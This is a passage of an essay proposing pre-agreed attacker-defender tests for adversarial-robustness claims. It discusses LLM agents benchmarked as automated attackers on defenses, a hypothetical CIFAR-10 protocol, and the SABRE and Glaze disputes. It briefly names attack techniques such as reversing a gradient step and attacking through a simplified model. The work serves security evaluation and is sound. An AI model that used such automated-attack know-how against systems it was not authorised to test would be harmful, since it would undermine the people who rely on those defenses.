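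Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented the final results at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and Sonnet 3.5 only 13%. Carlini says in the interview that the hard part of security work is finding the one piece that matters in a messy system, and in the exercises the agent doesn't have to find it.

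Those models are more than a year old, and newer agents may do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on existing attacks against language models, mostly by recombining earlier methods. The paper calls for automated attacks to become the minimum standard for testing a defense.

Automation makes attacking alone even cheaper. In the first tests for *AutoAdvExBench*, the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Automation also eases the shortage of attackers, because defenders can run an agent themselves before they publish, and the test doesn't depend on their motivation to break something they spent months building. Both changes reduce the need for a human partner when the only question is whether a known kind of attack succeeds.

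A defender learns much less when the agent fails. Suppose 90 of every 100 real defenses are breakable and agents break 37. Of the 63 that survive, 53 are still breakable, so surviving the test lowers the chance that a defense is breakable only from 90% to 84%. Defenders who want stronger evidence still need a better attacker, which for now is often a person.

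## What an agreed test between attacker and defender could add

A defender who finds a skilled attacker before publishing could go beyond asking for an informal look at the code and agree with the attacker on what to test and what each result would mean. The attacker could then try any attack. The protocol below is a hypothetical example.

### An illustrative protocol

Suppose a defender claims 60% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier when an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The baseline, an ordinary adversarially trained network, has 50%. Before the attack starts, the two sides agree on six things.

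| Term | In the example |
|---|---|
| Code and model | The defender gives an arbiter one version of the code and the trained model, and nobody changes either |
| Claim and threat model | 60% on the 10,000 test images, at most 8 steps per pixel, against an attacker with full access |
| How to judge success | The arbiter's own script measures every change and counts the wrong answers |
| Effort | 40 working hours by an experienced attacker, not counting the time computers spend running |
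| Meaning of the result | Three ranges of robust accuracy, each with a conclusion both sides accept |
| Publication | Both sides publish the result together, whatever it is |

The attacker alone chooses the attack, doesn't have to announce it and may change it at any time. The defender answers questions about the code but can't veto anything. The 40 hours begin only when the attacker has the code running, because the attacker could otherwise spend most of them getting outdated software libraries to work.

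The idea of a separate script comes from Zhang and colleagues, who adopted one after the bug in their first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their attack now saves its altered images to disk, and a second program only tests those images against the original defense. If the arbiter runs that second program and compares each altered image with its original, a bug in the attacker's code can't make the defense look broken when it isn't.

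The arbiter can also save the expert some work by first planting a weakness in the model and checking whether the defender's own attack finds it. When Zhang and colleagues did this for *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the original evaluation found the planted weakness only 60% of the time. A defender who gets a result like that should fix the evaluation before asking an expert to spend a week on the defense.

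### What each result would mean

The two sides write down the following conclusions before the attack.

| Robust accuracy after the attack | Images still classified correctly | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 5,000 or fewer | The claimed gain over the baseline is refuted |
| Above 50%, up to 57% | 5,001 to 5,700 | There may be a gain, but it is smaller than claimed |
| Above 57% | More than 5,700 | The claim survived 40 hours of expert attack |

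If the attacker brings the score down to 47%, the defender can't reply that 47% is still respectable. It may be, but the claim was an improvement over 50%. If the score falls to 54%, the attacker can't call the defense worthless, but the defender has to stop advertising a ten-point gain. Since 54% is an upper bound, the gain is at most four points. If the score falls only to 58.5%, the claim has survived, though later papers should cite 58.5% instead of 60%.

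The 57% threshold is arbitrary. It allows for a longer search finding a few adversarial examples that the defender missed. A strict attacker could argue for 59%, because on the best models in RobustBench, a new search changed the score by less than a tenth of a point. The attacker and defender need to agree on the threshold before either knows which choice would help them.

The baseline's 50% is also an upper bound. If few people have attacked the baseline, a strong attack might lower both scores without changing the gap between them. The two sides should therefore choose a baseline that many people have already tried to break, or spend the same 40 hours attacking it.

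They also need enough images. With 10,000, the sampling error is about half a point, which is small compared with the seven-point middle range. With 100, it would be about five points, and a defense with a true score of 57% would score 50% or lower nearly one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues used 100 images, which was enough to show a fall from 62% to 11% but would be too few here.

Their results also show how much the verdict can depend on when the attacker stops. The standard package of attacks left the defense with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A plain gradient attack with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%, and attacking through an easier version of the model lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging over the defense's randomness brought it to 27.5%, and further tuning to 11.3%. Under the thresholds above, an attacker who ran out of time at 54.0% would have reported a smaller gain from the defense,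 while one who reached 32.6% would have refuted the defense's claim.

If the attack breaks the defense, the defender may want to repair it. The agreement can allow one repair and one further attack of, say, 20 hours. The repaired version needs its own name and claim, so that the result for the first version stands.

### Guidance from other fields

*Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for adversarial collaborations at a computational neuroscience conference, which had supported 15 teams over four years. Opposing camps submit a proposal of about two pages, which other researchers can comment on. The camps then debate at a workshop for three to four hours, and have six months to write a joint paper on what they disagree about and how to resolve it.

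Teams often discovered that the two camps meant different things by words like "generalization". Other teams stalled after the workshop, when senior members had already enjoyed the debate and didn't need another publication. Blohm and colleagues recommend a deadline, a small grant, and an early-career researcher to drive the project, since junior researchers gain the most from a paper and may be less committed to either camp. They also warn that a joint paper can seem to commit everyone to every sentence, and suggest writing parts of it as a dialogue.

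Most of this advice would carry over to attackers and defenders, who have argued over the term "white-box" much as neuroscientists have over "generalization". A doctoral student could act as arbiter, hold the frozen model and write up the results, with a signed comment from each side. But the weekly or fortnightly meetings that Blohm and colleagues recommend suit a debate with no obvious test. An attacker and a defender need perhaps two meetings, one to agree on the terms and one to discuss the outcome. The advice also comes from people who run such a program and want others to copy it.

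*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) offers a template for disputes in philosophy and the foundations of physics that experiments can't readily resolve. An advocate defends one theory and a critic raises objections to it. This suits robustness research in one respect, because the critic doesn't need a rival theory, and attackers usually don't have one.

The template has five steps. First, the two sides identify their main disagreements and what would change their minds. The critic then states the strongest version of the theory, under the advocate's supervision, and develops objections to it. The advocate tries to answer using only what defenders of the theory have already published. They repeat the cycle of objections and replies until the critic concedes that the objections have not forced a revision "in the time allotted", or the advocate concedes that the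 theory needs something new.

An attacker could use the second step by spending an hour explaining the defense back to its designer. The time limit on the critic's concession also suits a failed attack, because the failure shows only that one person couldn't break the defense in 40 hours.

However, McQueen and Müller's publication rule would harm robustness research. They count a collaboration as publishable only if it produces a new argument or a revision of the theory. That is reasonable in philosophy, where people learn nothing from an objection that fails for familiar reasons. But if attackers and defenders adopted the rule, an expert could spend a week failing to break a defense and the result would go unpublished. McQueen and Müller developed the template from two of their own projects, in which they swapped roles, so there is little evidence yet of how it works for other people.

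### Proposals within machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried or proposed several parts of such an agreement. The organizers of *The pre-registration experiment*, a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, argued that the field rewards beating the best published score, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating them. The workshop's proceedings, published in PMLR, include papers on object tracking and video generation. A second workshop followed in 2021. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) made a similar case for research on language and argued for registered reports.

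A registered report on a robustness claim would differ slightly from one in psychology. The reviewers would approve the frozen model, the claim and the three conclusions, but the authors would leave the attack unspecified. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. In a robustness test, this question matters much more for the defender, who may have tried fifty versions and reported the luckiest, than for the attacker, who needs only one success.

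There is a precedent in another kind of AI testing for agreeing in advance on what a result would mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, asks developers to state which results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. This is meant to stop people from changing their criteria after seeing the scores.

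Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want machine-learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques. They point out that reviewers have only a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. NeurIPS alone received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Critics who miss the review period can write a blog post or publish somewhere less prominent, but few people notice. Preetum Nakkiran's comment in Distill, for instance, had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

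They would judge a critique by whether it is rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant, and would give the criticized researchers a special role in the review. One reason is that refutations can be wrong too, and they cite the faulty first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They also discuss InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. Carlini complained in 2020 that its designers called it private without defining privacy, which made it impossible to claim that an attack had broken it. An agreed test would have exposed that problem at once, because the two sides could not have filled in the row for the claim.

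The track that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper would reward attackers for papers that break defenses, but it would have no obvious place for failed expert attacks, which are the evidence defenders most lack.

NeurIPS has since adopted something close to it. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment, becomes an official track at the December 2026 conference. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal TMLR. The organizers welcome studies that either confirm a published claim or fail to reproduce it, so a joint test of a published defense could fit whatever its outcome. A test of an unpublished defense would still need another outlet, and the track does not require the original researchers to take part.

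### What it would have settled for SABRE

SABRE's designers claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against SABRE and 29% of the time against the best earlier defense, which means robust accuracies of 89% and 71%. Under the rule above, a score of 71% or less would have refuted the claimed gain, and the first break reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. If both sides had agreed on a version of the code, the dispute would have ended there.

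The dispute continued even after the third break. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), Carlini reports that the designers released a fourth version in June 2024. It contained no rounding, although they had earlier told him that rounding was a necessary part of the defense and that they had left it out of the first release by accident. When he ran the standard attack, the model's accuracy rose to 100%, so he reversed the attack's direction by negating its step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. He sent the designers the altered images, which an arbiter would have tested in minutes, but he writes that they were unwilling to check them despite several requests.

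Writing down the claim might have helped even more. In a reply to an earlier draft, which Carlini printed, SABRE's designers explained that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed specifically against SABRE to be outside the scope of their paper, and attacks without gradients to be outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can choose not to use it.

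If the designers had insisted on such a narrow claim during negotiations, the two sides might never have agreed on a test. But the designers would at least have learned that security researchers use "adaptive attack" in another sense, and they could have stated their own meaning in the paper. Reviewers could then have decided whether a defense against a fixed list of attacks was worth publishing. The test could not have established whether some other way of filtering noise from images could make a classifier robust, but neither side was arguing about that.

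### What it would have left open for Glaze

The Glaze dispute would have needed a longer agreement, covering the version of the program, the artists, the judges and the question to ask them. A joint study might also have recruited better judges, because some of the artists who were reluctant to help Hönig and colleagues might have taken part if Glaze's designers were also running it.

Suppose the two sides had agreed that the protection fails if imitations made from protected pictures win at least 45% of the votes, holds if they win at most 20%, and is partial in between. Noisy upscaling scored about 40% against Glaze, so the protection would have counted as partial, but it would have failed against a forger who kept the best of four attempts. The two sides would therefore also have needed to agree on whether the forger may choose among several attempts, and whether the comparison imitations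 may be chosen from the same number.

Even with a complete agreement, a verdict of "partial" would have left open the main question of whether partial protection is worth using for artists. The time limit also fits Glaze badly. Surviving 40 hours of attack is informative about a classifier that its owner can replace, but much less reassuring to an artist whose pictures a forger can keep for ten years.

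McQueen and Müller intend their template for policy proposals as well as theories, so it might help with the part of the dispute that a vote can't settle. The Glaze team's critics now claim that tools like Glaze can mislead artists into taking risks, but the team had rejected a broader claim. If each side had first described the other's position in terms the other accepted, they would have argued about the narrower claim.

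### Objections

An attacker may try less hard to break a coauthor's defense. Attackers now usually have to break a defense to get a paper, which gives them a strong reason to keep trying. The promise to publish either way weakens that reason, and a friendly working relationship may weaken it further. The protocol helps somewhat, because the attacker signs a statement that the defense survived and will be embarrassed if someone else quickly breaks it. The attacker can also publish a full log of the work, as Carlini did for the honeypot defense, and a conference could offer a prize for a break, paid by someone other than the defender. But none of these measures would reveal that an attacker had a promising idea and didn't pursue it.

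Delay is less of a problem. Forty hours is a week's work, and the defender can post the paper in the meantime with a note that the test is under way. Negotiation could take longer, so the two sides should set a deadline for it and abandon the joint test if they miss it. When people already rely on a defense, the agreement also has to let the attacker warn them of a break immediately, so that the defender can't use the joint test to hide it.

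The protocol doesn't stop defenders who suspect a flaw from declining. If only confident defenders volunteer, the share whose claims survive would be a poor measure of defenses in general. But confidence is a poor guide to robustness. Nearly all the designers of the thirteen defenses that failed in 2020 had tried adaptive attacks of their own and presumably trusted the results, so an agreed test would probably still catch many mistakes. A conference could also require a test before giving a defense paper an award, though attackers would still have to break everyone else's defenses uninvited.

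Expert time is scarce, but the shortage is manageable if the tests stay short. Giving 40 hours to each of the 211 defense papers that Carlini and colleagues collected for their benchmark of automated attacks would take 8,440 hours, or about ten and a half weeks from each of 20 experts. If AI agents first eliminated 37% of the defenses, the share they broke in that benchmark, each expert would need under seven weeks. That is still a lot to ask of volunteers, and it doesn't include the time spent negotiating the tests. It would be sensible to reserve agreed tests for defenses that have survived automated attacks and that people might use, or whose designers claim a new principle.

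The hardest problem is that readers will put too much trust in claims that survive the test. Suppose that 90 of every 100 claims would fail against the best possible attack, and that an expert finds a good enough attack in 40 hours for 80% of those. The expert refutes 72 claims. Of the 28 that survive, 18 are still false, so a claim that has passed the test is more likely to be wrong than right. If the expert caught 95% of the false claims instead, about 31% of the survivors would be false.

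Nobody knows the real figures, and the planted-weakness test gives only a rough idea of how often an attack succeeds when it should. The agreed wording, that a claim "survived 40 hours of expert attack", is accurate, but people who cite the paper will be tempted to shorten it to "robust". Researchers can make this harder by printing the hours and date next to the score wherever it appears. They can also leave the frozen model online so anyone who breaks it later can replace the score with a lower one.
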